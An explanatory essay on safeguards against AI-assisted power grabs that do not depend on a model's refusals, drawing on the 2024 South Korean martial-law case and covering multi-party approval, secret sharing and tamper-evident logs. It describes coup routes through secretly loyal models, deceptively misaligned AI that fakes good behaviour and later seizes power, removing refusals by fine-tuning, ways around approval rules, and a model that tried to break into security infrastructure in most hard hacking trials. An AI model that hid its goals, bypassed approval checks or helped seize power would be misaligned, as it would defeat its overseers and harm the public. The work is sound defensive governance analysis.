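# Safeguards against AI-assisted power grabs that do not rely on the model's own dispositions

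## Why some safeguards must work even if the model does not refuse

An AI-assisted power grab is an attempt by a person or a small group to use AI to gain or keep illegitimate power over a country or an institution. Examples include a general sending autonomous drones against parliament, a president using AI systems to weaken the courts and the opposition until no election can remove him, and a company executive building AI that secretly obeys him and selling it to the army.

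Developers and governments can guard against AI-assisted power grabs by working on the *model disposition*, meaning what a trained model is inclined to do or refuse, for instance by training it to refuse to help with a coup. They can also set up an *external check*, a safeguard that works whatever the model is inclined to do. Examples include a rule that two people must approve a dangerous use and a record of that use held by an outsider. The case for external checks starts with an older safeguard, which is that power grabs have required the help of people who could refuse.

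### The people a power grab has needed

A power grab needs troops to move, officials to sign documents and clerks to turn up for work, and any of them may hesitate or refuse. This happened recently in South Korea, and the case is unusually well documented.

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Election Commission and the National Assembly, where his opponents held the majority. The constitution lets the Assembly demand an end to martial law, so the outcome depended on whether enough members could reach the chamber before soldiers cleared it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Former South Korean president receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026), a quorum broke through a military blockade and voted unanimously against the decree, which lasted about six hours. In February 2026 a Seoul court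 sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection, and his appeal was still pending in September.

The Assembly had time to vote, at 01:02, because several officers delayed Yoon. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) collects their stories. The army's helicopters needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's approval to cross Seoul's airspace. He refused three times, starting at 22:46, because those requesting the flight would not give a clear purpose for it, and the helicopters arrived about 40 minutes late. At the Defense Counterintelligence Command, the legal director and all six of her colleagues in the legal office objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers. A lawmaker told The Korea Times (2024) that the servers were not removed because members of the unit in effect refused to take them. The legal director of the Army's 1st Corps advised that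 its orders were illegal, and the corps sent no troops, though other corps did.

The Constitutional Court took a similar view when it removed Yoon from office in April 2025. The judges attributed the Assembly's speed that night to the resistance of citizens and the passive conduct of soldiers and police, according to the translation in Korean TOPIK's *South Korea's Court Impeaches President Yoon Seok-yeol* (2025).

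Many people obeyed, though. A court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and 18 years for their part in the insurrection (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026). The trial court found that Yoon had told one of them, Kwak Jong-keun of the Army Special Warfare Command, to break down the Assembly's doors and drag out the people inside (The Dong-Ilbo, *Court rejects Yoon’s martial law claim*, 2026). Kwak says he received the order but did not relay it (OPB, *After trying to impose martial law*, 2024). He had still sent the troops, and he was sentenced to nine years.

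Colonel Cho Sung-hyun's role is less clear. Won credits him with keeping his soldiers from crossing Seogang Bridge on the way to the Assembly, and the state gave him a medal for it in 2025. In August 2026 a special prosecutor charged him with taking part in the insurrection, although an earlier one had declined to. The dispute is about when he gave his orders. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘내부고발’ 홍장원, ‘회군 지시’ 조성현 재판행...내란특검 판단 뒤집혔다*, investigators found that Cho told a major at about 01:04 that everyone inside the Assembly had to come out, and told him to wait nearby and stay out only at about 01:20, well after the vote. Cho denies all the charges. The same prosecutor charged Hong Jang-won, a former deputy head of the intelligence service whom Won also lists among the resisters. Hong says he only passed on an instruction from his director.

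Refusal in Seoul was patchy and sometimes late, and in a few cases people may have been waiting to see who would prevail. It still helped, because an operation of that size needs many people at once, and hesitation at several points adds up. In Won's account, Colonel Kim asked what the flight was for, got no proper answer, and withheld an approval that the helicopters needed. Nothing in the account suggests that he had to decide whether martial law was constitutional.

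If software had held his post, with instructions to clear any flight that carried a valid military authorisation, the helicopters would have reached the Assembly at about 23:00, two hours before the vote instead of 80 minutes. If software had also replaced the people in the legal offices and the cockpits, nobody would have been left to hesitate. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a list of proposals from the research organisation Forethought, uses the South Korean refusals as its example of a check that AI staff could remove. Automation would also remove the friction that a large bureaucracy creates for its leaders simply by being large.

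### Three routes to a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, well beyond the systems of 2025. It describes three routes by which such AI could enable a power grab.

An AI workforce could be openly loyal to the leaders of an institution. In one scenario, an army buys robots during a crisis. The head of state is commander-in-chief and reasonably argues that the robots should obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In some situations the robots will then carry out an illegal order. This could happen even if no one was planning a coup when the army bought the robots. The robots also don't have to make up the whole army, since past coups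 have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

Models could also carry a *secret loyalty*, a hidden tendency, deliberately trained into a model, to serve a particular person or group. The person most likely to do this is an executive at a leading AI company. According to the authors, doing it to a prominent model unnoticed would have been very difficult in 2025, because the work needed a lot of skilled labour and colleagues would have seen it. Once AI does the research, the executive can give the work to AI instead. A model with the loyalty can then train it into its successors, and a later generation may end up in military systems whose buyers do not know about it. The defences are mostly controls on who may alter a model.

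The remaining route is *exclusive access*, where only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. It does not require robots in the army. Companies already use new models internally for months before release, and rising costs or a government takeover of AI development could leave very few companies at the frontier. Within each company, automated research would reduce the number of employees who need the best models. A few executives or officials might then have superhuman help with hacking into military systems, secretly building weapons or planning a conventional takeover, while everyone who might oppose them has only weaker AI.

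Each route can make the others easier. An executive with exclusive access can give models loyalties that outside auditors lack the tools to find, and research systems that openly obey him will do the work. These are scenarios, and a reader may doubt that institutions would hand over so much so carelessly. But every route includes work that human staff could once have refused and that a model would now do. The obvious remedy is therefore to train the model to refuse.

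### Refusal as a disposition

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) adopts that remedy. The document describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training them. It starts from the same history, in which people who seized power illegitimately needed soldiers, officials and citizens to go along, and warns that advanced AI could make their cooperation unnecessary. It therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that such attempts have required. Just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

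The instruction makes it a "hard constraint" that the model never help with a flagrant attempt to seize illegitimate and unprecedented control, whatever the argument. In milder cases, the model should use judgement, considering whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the action is open or depends on concealment.

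Training a model to refuse to help with a power grab is a good idea, and Forethought recommends training of the same general kind. It restores a check that automation removed, and it needs no extra staff. Every copy of the model has the same disposition, including copies working where no auditor can go. It can also cover cases that no rule-writer foresaw. Askell and colleagues also tell the model to grow more suspicious of persuasive arguments for crossing a hard line, which ought to help against a leader with clever lawyers. If the disposition holds, a would-be dictator with an AI workforce faces something like the problem Yoon faced with his officers.

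Claude's constitution states how Anthropic intends the model to behave, but Askell and colleagues themselves warn that its behaviour may not always match that intent. Training can fail. A model may refuse a blunt request but comply when the user rephrases it, or the developers may never have tested the situation where refusal matters. Forethought describes it as fundamentally difficult, as of 2025, to make AI systems resist people determined to get around their training.

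A power-seeker may also have access to a model that does not refuse. Developers keep *guardrail-free models*, also called helpful-only models, which have no refusal training or usage filters, and some employees work with them. Companies will probably restrict that access as models grow more dangerous, but the restrictions may not apply to the chief executive, who can claim to need an unfiltered and unmonitored model for productivity. Askell and colleagues wrote their document for Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and they note that the company has some specialised models that it does not fully fit.

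Someone can also deliberately retrain a model to stop refusing. A trained model consists of its *model weights*, the numbers that training has produced, and whoever holds them can run or alter the model. *Fine-tuning* is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. Developers collect examples of the behaviour they want, then adjust the weights until the model produces it more often. If the examples show a model complying with requests that the original would have refused, the refusals can weaken or disappear. Technical staff fine-tune models constantly in ordinary research, so a harmful run need not look unusual, and Forethought treats the defence against it as a matter for more research. If someone steals the weights or a faction bypasses Anthropic's official decision-making, Askell and colleagues want Claude to stop treating those people as legitimate overseers. But Claude's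 tendency to follow that instruction is itself a disposition, and the people who hold the weights can train it away like any other.

Finally, a model can sincerely oppose power grabs and still not recognize that it is helping with one. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude could contribute to a catastrophe unknowingly, and their hard constraints apply where the model knows, or thinks it quite likely, that it is crossing a line. A careful plotter would split the work into pieces, and much of it would look like lobbying or legal research. Searching for a weakness in a military network looks the same whether the purpose is to repair the weakness or to exploit it.

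People also have trouble recognising unlawful orders. At the first hearing in Colonel Cho's trial, in November 2026, the judge asked him why he thought citizens were blocking the Assembly's doors. His lawyers answered that it had been hard to tell, in the circumstances, which of his orders were unlawful, according to OhmyNews' *'내란 가담 안했다'는 조성현에게 재판장이 건넨 질문*. The court may not believe them, but an earlier episode is a clearer example. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports the charge that Yoon sent drones over Pyongyang in about October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. To the people who launched the drones, the mission may well have looked like any other covert operation against a hostile neighbour. A model with a narrow task and no view of the president's plans would be even less able to tell what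 the mission was for.

### One disposition against two dangers

Refusal is meant to prevent power grabs by AI as well as by humans. AI researchers worry that a *misaligned* model, one with goals its developers did not intend, might take power for itself. Askell and colleagues list a global takeover among the outcomes they would consider most catastrophic, whether by AIs with goals contrary to humanity's or by a group of humans using AI, including Anthropic's own employees. They rely heavily on the model's trained character to prevent both.

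This arrangement is vulnerable to what engineers call a *common-cause failure*, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. For example, a second backup generator protects a hospital if the first breaks down, but a flood can disable both if they are in the same basement.

A single failure in training could leave a model willing both to seize power itself and to help a person seize it. Suppose a model comes out of training with a hidden goal of its own, and behaves well in tests because good behaviour gets it deployed. Its apparent unwillingness to seize power is then a pretence. Its apparent unwillingness to help a general seize power may well be a pretence too, and the model will help the general whenever that serves its goal. Forethought describes a possible outcome in which a leader stages a coup with deceptively misaligned AI, the coup succeeds for a time, and the AI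 then takes power from the leader.

Even if training worked fairly well, developers would still face a conflict between two goals. To guard against misaligned AI, they want a model that lets its overseers correct it or shut it down, but to guard against a coup, they want a model that defies its overseers when the overseers are the ones plotting. Askell and colleagues reconcile these goals by tying the model's deference to Anthropic's legitimate processes. This is sensible, but it depends heavily on a single judgement about who is legitimate. A model that gets this judgement wrong will either serve a usurper or resist the people who are rightly trying to fix it.

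The two failures may not occur together. A model with strange goals might still refuse to help with a coup, and a model retrained to obey one person might have no ambitions of its own. The likelihood that they coincide has to be calculated. Even so, a second layer of refusal training adds less protection than it appears to, because whatever defeated the first layer may also defeat the second. A different kind of protection has to come from outside the model.

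### A test for external checks

People can easily mistake a safeguard that depends on the model's disposition for an external check, particularly when it comes with a policy document and a monitoring team. We can tell the two apart by assuming that the model will do whatever its user tells it to do, and whatever would serve its own ends if it has any. An external check would still stop, delay or expose a power grab under that assumption.

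Assuming that the model does not refuse means assuming that refusal training has failed. The training therefore cannot be counted as a safeguard in this scenario, though that is no reason to abandon it.

Requiring a second person's approval can work even if the model does not refuse. If the computer system will not start a fine-tuning run until a second employee has approved it, the model's willingness to help makes no difference. Colonel Kim's control of the airspace worked the same way, since the helicopter crews needed his approval however willing they were to fly. For this safeguard to work, the system has to enforce the rule so that a hurried executive cannot skip it, the model must have no means of forging the approval, and the second person has to be free to say no.

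A log held by outsiders also works when the model does not refuse, but it is a weaker safeguard because it cannot stop misuse by itself. If an auditor or a court holds a record of every use of a powerful model, and neither the user nor the model can alter it, there is evidence of misuse even when the model complies. That evidence helps only if the dangerous use went through the logged system and someone with the power to act reads the record in time.

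AI monitors are a harder case because the safeguard is itself a model. A second model reads what the first is doing and raises an alarm, which is attractive because no human staff could read that much. But if the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, or comes from the same training process, whatever corrupted one may have corrupted the other, and an executive who can retrain the first can probably retrain the second. An AI monitor therefore meets this standard only if it is sound, and someone has to establish that by independent means. A model from a different developer, controlled by different people, is a better candidate than a closely related one. Forethought makes a related point against merging all frontier AI work into one project. Systems from several comparable developers can monitor each other, which is not possible when one developer is far ahead of the rest.

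A safeguard that passes the test does not depend on the model's inclinations, but it may still be weak. External checks depend on people, who can be frightened or replaced, and a sufficiently powerful leader may abolish the check. How well a check holds up depends heavily on who that leader is. Forethought names heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Any check should be judged against these three groups and the misaligned model.

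A company executive has authority over the staff, the computers and the model weights. He can reassign a reluctant approver or ask for an exemption, but he commands no troops and the state can prosecute him. A head of government may have no direct access to the weights, but she can appoint officials, invoke emergency powers, classify records and put pressure on suppliers, so she may be able to rewrite a check that consists of a government rule. A military commander works inside a chain of command that already divides authority. He usually needs to control only part of the forces for a short time, so delaying him by 40 minutes can help a great deal.

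A misaligned model has no office or legal powers, but it can work fast, run as many copies, and use whatever access its developer has given it to the systems it runs on, possibly including those that record and approve its work. Unlike a person, it can't be deterred by the threat of prison. A check on such a model therefore has to block the action outright or alert people while they can still shut the model down.

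## Requiring several people to approve sensitive uses

Under *multi-party authorization*, a computer system blocks an action until a set number of people approve it. This gives the system the equivalent of Colonel Kim's control over the airspace. An AI developer could require such approval for copying model weights, fine-tuning a model or running one without guardrails. Forethought suggests it for guardrail-free models, although a developer could also choose not to train those.

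Requiring more than one person for sensitive actions is older than AI. The most secure vaults open only with two people's keys, and manufacturers, food producers and financial firms have more than one person review certain steps. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) cited these precedents and called the same arrangement necessary for securing advanced AI. It proposed applying the rule to every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. Employees would have only temporary access to the critical systems, and to get it they would have to ask a coworker and give a business reason.

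### One request from start to finish

By May 2025 Anthropic had automated this rule for model weights. It was part of ASL-3, the protections the company applies to models that could seriously help someone build chemical or biological weapons. Suppose a researcher working under such a system wants to copy the weights of an unreleased model to another group of machines for a test.

For an approval rule to work, the person requesting access must start with none, because someone with a standing permission never has to ask. Removing standing permissions is slow, and both leading developers were still doing it in the summer of 2026. Anthropic reported reducing the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026), and OpenAI also reported reducing standing privileges (*Pacing model development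 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Automated accounts deserve as much attention as human ones, because if a nightly backup job can always read the weights, anyone who can edit the job can read them too.

Next she makes the request. According to Anthropic's 2025 description, the employee has to authenticate with a physical security key, a small device that proves her identity to the system, and give a justification. A thief with only her password can't authenticate without the device. The justification serves the same purpose as Colonel Kim's question about what the flight was for. "Research" would be a useless answer, but if she names the model, the files, the destination and the test, the approver can check those details, and an investigator can later compare what she said with what she did.

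A second person then approves or refuses the request. Anthropic requires this approval at the time of the request, so an earlier general approval does not count. A well-designed system would also prevent the requester from using a second account to approve their own request, and would show the approver exactly what the requester is about to do.

If the approver agrees, the system issues a temporary credential. According to Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, staff with privileged cloud accounts have to authenticate again every hour, and the system rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations. A stolen credential is therefore of little use on the thief's own machines. When a credential expires, the user loses access but keeps anything already copied. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the environments where it keeps its weights, so that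 a file of several terabytes would take a long time to copy out.

An approval usually gives the requester access for a limited time, such as an hour. During that time, she can do whatever her access permits, including things she never mentioned in her request. A stricter system would run only the commands and code that the approver had read in advance, which would be much safer but much slower.

Finally, the system records who made the request, the reason they gave, who approved it and what the requester then did. The record is useful only if nobody can change it undetected, which requires separate mechanisms.

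OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a similar arrangement, in which an internal service called AccessManager sent each request to the approvers that a written policy named for that resource. Access to storage holding model weights was temporary and needed approval from several people. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company still uses multi-party approval and detailed logging to protect unreleased weights, but the framework does not specify who the approvers are or how many are needed.

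These accounts come from the companies themselves and mostly concern model weights, but someone trying to seize power may be satisfied with using the model. For access to unreleased models through an interface, OpenAI lists authorised personnel, regular review of permissions, rate limits and monitoring. OpenAI does not claim that the list is complete, but it includes no second approver for this kind of access. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, likewise recommends encrypting the weights of deployed models and restricting access to them by role. Role-based controls determine who is eligible for access but do not require anyone to review a particular use.

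An incident at Anthropic shows why the use of models needs its own check. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software call a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. Nobody took any weights, so a rule that guards only the weights would not have prevented this.

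"Sophisticated insiders" were outside the scope of Anthropic's ASL-3 protections in 2025, and still were in February 2026. Anthropic defines them as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request time-limited access to those systems. It therefore does not claim to defend against anyone entitled to request this access. The approval rule may still stop some of them, but its main purpose is to make a single stolen account less useful. Forethought asks for much stronger security, which would hold against the most senior people in the company.

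### Software rules and split keys

Whether the rule holds against senior people depends first on what enforces it, which is usually software. The weights sit in cloud storage, and an access service checks its database for a second person's approval before it issues a credential. An administrator of the service can lower the threshold from two people to one, add a friend to the list of approvers, or create a second account and approve his own request. An administrator of the storage may be able to bypass the service entirely, since only the service requires a second person. Both administrators probably work for the executive the rule is meant to restrain.

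Developers can make an approval rule harder to bypass by requiring several people to approve changes to the rule itself. In 2024 OpenAI required multi-party approval before anyone could merge code into the live version of its research infrastructure. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to the code that runs its security systems, and its engineers have to sign their changes cryptographically. These measures block the easy ways around the rule, but somebody usually holds a master account for the whole cloud environment, so the safeguard still depends on who controls that account.

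Cryptography offers a firmer barrier, because a developer can encrypt the weights and divide the decryption key among several people so that no administrator holds the whole key. The standard method is *k-of-n secret sharing*, which splits a secret into n shares so that any k of them can recover it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the method in 1979.

Suppose the secret is the number 7 and we want any two of three people to be able to recover it. We pick a straight line that has height 7 at x = 0, such as

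y = 7 + 3x.

Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. We choose a line that has height 7 at x = 0 and rises by 3 per step, so its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16. We give these three points to the three people in order and delete the line. If the first two meet, they see that the line rises by 3 per step, and going back one step from 10 gives 7. If the first and third meet, they see a rise of 6 over two steps, which is also 3 per step, so they get 7 too. One person alone can't work out the secret, because lines of every slope pass through a single point. To require three people, we would use a parabola, which takes three points to fix, and we would use higher-degree curves to require more.

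With ordinary numbers, a single share reveals something about the secret. If the first person knows that the line slopes upwards, she knows that the secret is less than 10. Real schemes avoid this by using finite-field arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at some prime, like hours on a clock. Suppose the prime is 17 and the slope is chosen at random from 0 to 16. The three shares are still 10, 13 and 16, but a secret of 12 now fits the first share as well as 7 does. The slope would be 15, because 12 + 15 = 27, which wraps around to 10. Every possible secret from 0 to 16 fits the first share with exactly one slope, so the first person has learned nothing about the secret. Real keys use the same method with much larger primes.

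The choice of k and n is a compromise between preventing conspiracy and preserving access. If two of three people are required, one can lose her share or fall ill without locking everyone out, but any two can conspire. Requiring all three means that all of them would have to conspire, but it also lets any one of them permanently destroy access.

However, somebody has to rebuild the key to use it, and secret sharing doesn't limit its use after that. Whoever controls the machine where this happens can keep a copy and later decrypt the weights without asking anyone. The developer can reduce this risk by rebuilding the key inside a tamper-resistant chip that performs one approved operation and never releases the key. Alternatively, the developer can use a *threshold* scheme, in which each person does part of the calculation with their own share and nobody ever assembles the whole key.

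Even then, the weights are decrypted at the end. A model that thousands of employees use every day has its weights decrypted in the memory of many machines all day, where splitting the key doesn't protect them. The method therefore suits archived weights better than models in use. For a running model, it may be more promising to split the power to sign instructions. For example, the machines would accept a new fine-tuning job only if it carried a signature that k people had jointly produced. An administrator could still try to replace the software that checks the signature, but that would be more conspicuous than changing the number of required approvals from 2 to 1 in a settings file.

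### Who chooses the approvers

A rule that two people must approve can be strong or nearly worthless, depending on who picks the two.

Suppose, for illustration, that each employee would wrongly consent to a harmful request with probability 0.2. If the system names two approvers in advance, both consent with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Now suppose that the requester may ask any ten colleagues and needs two of them to agree. The chance that none consents is 0.8¹⁰, or about 10.7%, and the chance that exactly one consents is 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or about 26.8%. In every other case the requester gets two approvals, so he succeeds about 62% of the time, even though the employees are no less honest and the rule still requires two people to approve.

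| Rule | Chance that the harmful request succeeds |
|---|---|
| Two named approvers must both consent | 4% |
| Any two of five people he may ask | 26% |
| Any two of ten people he may ask | 62% |
| Any two of twenty people he may ask | 93% |
| Any three of ten people he may ask | 32% |

Raising the threshold to three approvals helps less if the requester can choose whom to ask. A requester who needs three consents but may ask ten people is eight times as likely to succeed as one who needs consent from two people he did not choose. In a company with thousands of employees, he could easily find ten people to ask. A real plotter's chances would be higher than these figures suggest, because he would start with the colleagues most likely to say yes.

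If each approver has a one-in-five chance of consenting to an improper request, someone who needs two consents would have to ask ten people on average, and the eight who refused would know about the attempt. This only helps if refusals have consequences. In many systems a refused request lapses, and the requester can send it to somebody else. A better system would assign approvers at random from people qualified to understand the request. It would treat a refusal as final unless a designated reviewer reopened the case, and it would show earlier refusals to anyone who saw a later version of the same request.

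All these calculations assume that people decide independently, so that one person's consent does not change the probability of another's. Approvers who report to the requester do not. If two subordinates always make the same decision, and each consents 20% of the time, both consent 20% of the time and the second approver adds no protection. Pressure also makes each subordinate more likely to consent. If each would consent 80% of the time because the boss is asking, both consent at least 60% of the time, however the system selected them, and 64% of the time if they decide independently.

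Requiring two signatures restrains an executive much less when the other signer is on his own staff, because he can fire her or cut her pay. At least one approver should be someone whose job and salary he does not control. A board member or an outside body, for example, could hold one of the required shares of a key. Companies will dislike this because an outside approver has to learn about unreleased products and be available when researchers need an answer, but one approver who can refuse without losing her job is a stronger safeguard than several who cannot.

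### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The best-known precedent comes from the American nuclear forces. Their rules require at least two authorised people to be present when anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, each able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. In the launch centres for Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys together, and the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both.

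This is a good model. Its designers made it physically awkward for one person to act alone instead of relying on the officers' good character, even though the military screens them carefully. They also made the second officer competent, which is easy to forget. A second person who does not understand what the first is doing cannot judge whether to object.

The rule protects against unauthorised use, such as a launch by a deranged officer or a thief, but not against an unlawful order from the authorised person. Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and nobody else, including the defense secretary, has to agree. The launch officers check that the order is authentic. They have a duty to refuse a plainly illegal order, but they cannot tell from a valid code whether the president had a lawful reason for sending it. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a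 Minuteman launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and eventually forced him out of the service.

An AI company could easily create an approval rule with the same strength and weakness. If the approvers only confirm that a request really comes from the chief executive, they protect the company against someone impersonating him but not against the chief executive himself. To restrain him too, they need the authority to ask what the request is for and to refuse it if they do not like the answer, and his approval alone must not be enough. The distinction between confirming who made a request and judging its purpose also matters for orders to autonomous weapons.

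### What approval costs, and how it becomes routine

Approval takes time from both the requester, who has to wait, and the approver, who has to stop her own work. As a hypothetical example, if a company's staff made 1,000 sensitive requests a week and each took an approver six minutes, approval would take 100 hours a week, the time of two and a half full-time employees. If the approver had to spend an hour reading the code for each request, it would take 25 full-time employees. The wait may be a bigger problem than the approvers' workload, particularly for a researcher who wants to try twenty small variations in an afternoon.

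Little has been published on the burden of requiring several approvals, because developers report on whole security programmes. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that securing its research environments had meant "great cost and delays to frontier research", but that effort included isolating workloads and cutting machines off from the internet. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring of 2026, also for a much broader programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company has since built prototype environments with extreme security practices and run workloads in them to measure how much they reduce productivity. Results from such tests would be more useful than guesses, including the guess that strict approval is too burdensome.

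Efficiency also matters for safety. Forethought points out that companies are more likely to adopt efficient measures, and to keep them when under pressure. A rule that frustrates researchers also gives executives a respectable reason to abolish it.

The other danger is that people stop checking what they approve. The closest AI evidence comes from Anthropic's checks on *training environments*, the simulated tasks on which it trains its models. Automated monitors flagged environments that might reward cheating, and people decided whether each flag was correct. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It later found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The reviewers' job was very similar to approving access to weights, because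 they had to decide quickly whether something that is usually fine was fine this time.

People in other fields have long approved things they should have refused or checked. In 2022 an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password sent him repeated login approval requests until he accepted one. During the American foreclosure crisis, an employee of the lender GMAC Mortgage who was supposed to check the facts in the documents he signed testified that he signed about 10,000 a month, or roughly one for every minute of his working day.

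Hospitals often require two nurses to check certain drugs, and the second is supposed to work out the dose independently. In a 2021 study by Johanna Westbrook and colleagues, observers watched nurses at a children's hospital give more than 5,000 doses. Nearly all the nurses did a double check where the hospital required one, but only about 1% of the checks were independent. In most of the others, the first nurse told the second what to expect. The researchers found no significant link between the mandatory checks and fewer errors. A second engineer who reads "routine copy for evaluation, same as yesterday" is in much the same position as the second nurse.

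Even attentive approvers can all make the same mistake. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them nearly $900 million. The bank's procedure required three people to enter, check and approve the payment. All three did so, but they had all misunderstood which boxes to tick in the payment software. This was a common-cause failure, and a fourth approver with the same training would probably have ticked the same boxes.

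The most useful remedy is probably to ask for approval less often. If the system handles harmless requests automatically and sends people only the few that could matter, approvers can spend an hour on each. An approver should write down what she thinks the action will do before she reads the requester's account of it. The company should also send her some bad requests on purpose, because passing 2,000 legitimate requests doesn't show whether she would stop an illegitimate one, while ten planted requests would give a fair idea. Forethought recommends a similar test on a larger scale, in which a team tries to get unauthorised access to guardrail-free models under realistic conditions.

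### Emergencies, collusion and AI approvers

Almost every approval system has a way around it, because approvers sleep and the approval service itself can break down. Engineers call this *break-glass* access, after the fire alarm behind a pane of glass. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that allowing exceptions was sometimes vital, with other controls to compensate. A year later, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. OpenAI's job advertisement *Engineering Manager, Identity and Access Platform* lists exceptional use of break-glass access as one aim of the post, which suggests that work remained.

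Someone planning a power grab can use an emergency to justify it. President Yoon's decree, for example, was an emergency measure. A chief executive could cite a real or exaggerated cyberattack as the reason for taking sole control of the models.

In an emergency, the best approach is to require approval for adding power but not for stopping a model. Any one of several people should be able to pause a model or revoke a credential immediately, without approval, since a mistaken pause usually causes only a delay. OpenAI's monitoring already works roughly like this. When its monitors raise their highest alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. Emergency access that adds power, by opening the weights or switching off a filter, should still need approval from a second person, drawn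 from a rota that covers the night. If that is impossible, the access should be narrow, expire within hours and trigger an immediate notification to someone outside the company's chain of command. The people who used it should then have to justify it to a reviewer they did not appoint.

Collusion is harder to deal with, because two people who agree to cheat still satisfy the rule. Friends may also get used to approving each other's requests to save time, so that if one of them later turns malicious, the other approves the request without checking it. Or one may be acting under duress, and Anthropic's 2025 threat model includes attackers who coerce employees into helping. Random assignment is the best defence here too, since a plotter who cannot predict his approver has to corrupt most of the pool. Drawing the approvers from different departments, and one of them from outside the company,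 makes that harder still. These measures won't stop a conspiracy that includes everyone who understands the system, but needing that many people removes much of the advantage that AI was supposed to give the plotters.

The newest gap is approval by AI. As agents do more of the work, they make more of the requests, faster than people can review them, so companies turn to other models for review. In 2024 OpenAI used GPT-4 in its AccessManager system only to suggest which permission a user needed, and people still approved the request. By 2025 Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. In August 2026 Anthropic described automated review of changes to infrastructure code before they take effect, and OpenAI said it expected models to do most security work soon.

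Some of these systems can already deny an agent's action. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test of whether agents try to get around one automated check, called *auto-review*. Each trial began just after a denial, and the agent failed if it tried a similar command again or exploited a badly configured system to get around the check. Astra, OpenAI's new model, never tried to circumvent auto-review. This is encouraging, but it reflects Astra's disposition, and an approval system should hold against a model that does try. In a related test, OpenAI gave its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks without the usual safeguards, and in 56% of trials the model tried to get into the surrounding security infrastructure. If such a model could reach an approval service, it could attack that too.

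Approval by a model also shares the weakness of AI monitors, since an executive who can retrain both models controls both approvals, and the second is no longer an independent check. The safest arrangement is to let AI reviewers refuse a request or pass it to a person, but never to count their consent towards the required number. If a reviewer were subverted, it might fail to object, but the human approvers would be no worse off than without it. Each human approver should confirm with a physical key that software cannot press. This prevents a misaligned model from forging her consent, although it could still persuade her to give it.

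The agents also need their own permissions. An agent that uses an employee's login can do everything the employee can, and afterwards nobody can tell which of them did it. The same OpenAI advertisement describes a better design, in which each agent gets time-limited permission for particular actions and never shares credentials. This would keep the number of human decisions manageable, because a person could approve a well-defined task once and the system would block the agent from doing anything outside it. The person would still have to understand the task, and a plotter could use a capable model to make it sound routine.

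## Keeping records of use that cannot be quietly changed

An approver decides before the requester has done anything, so she can judge only what he says he will do. A record of what he did lets someone check afterwards. The requester or the executive he works for may want to change that record. Engineers therefore keep it in a *tamper-evident log*, where anyone who holds an earlier fingerprint of the log can detect a later change or deletion.

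### What the record should contain

Suppose an investigator suspects that a chief executive has used an unreleased model to prepare a takeover. For each session, she needs to know who made the request, which version of the model answered, what instructions it received, which tools and how much computing power it used, and who approved the session. The version matters because a guardrail-free model may have almost the same name as the public one. The list of tools shows whether the model only wrote text or also logged in to other machines. She can compare the computing power with the reading on an outside meter.

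A log entry reading "approved" is weak evidence if the requester's own software wrote it. The entry should point to an approval that a separate system recorded for that exact action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented case in which an AI agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks a confirmation in its chat window. The agent's own software records the click, but the firm's authorisation server, the separate system that issues permissions, has no permission on file for that recipient and that document, so the email breaks the firm's policy.

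The log should also include exceptions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording every waiver of a normal control alongside the technical events, with the name of the person who granted it, the reason and the limits. These may be the most valuable entries, since a plotter will probably rely on an exception. The system should write each entry when the event happens, because reconstructing the record at the end of a job gives people time to alter it.

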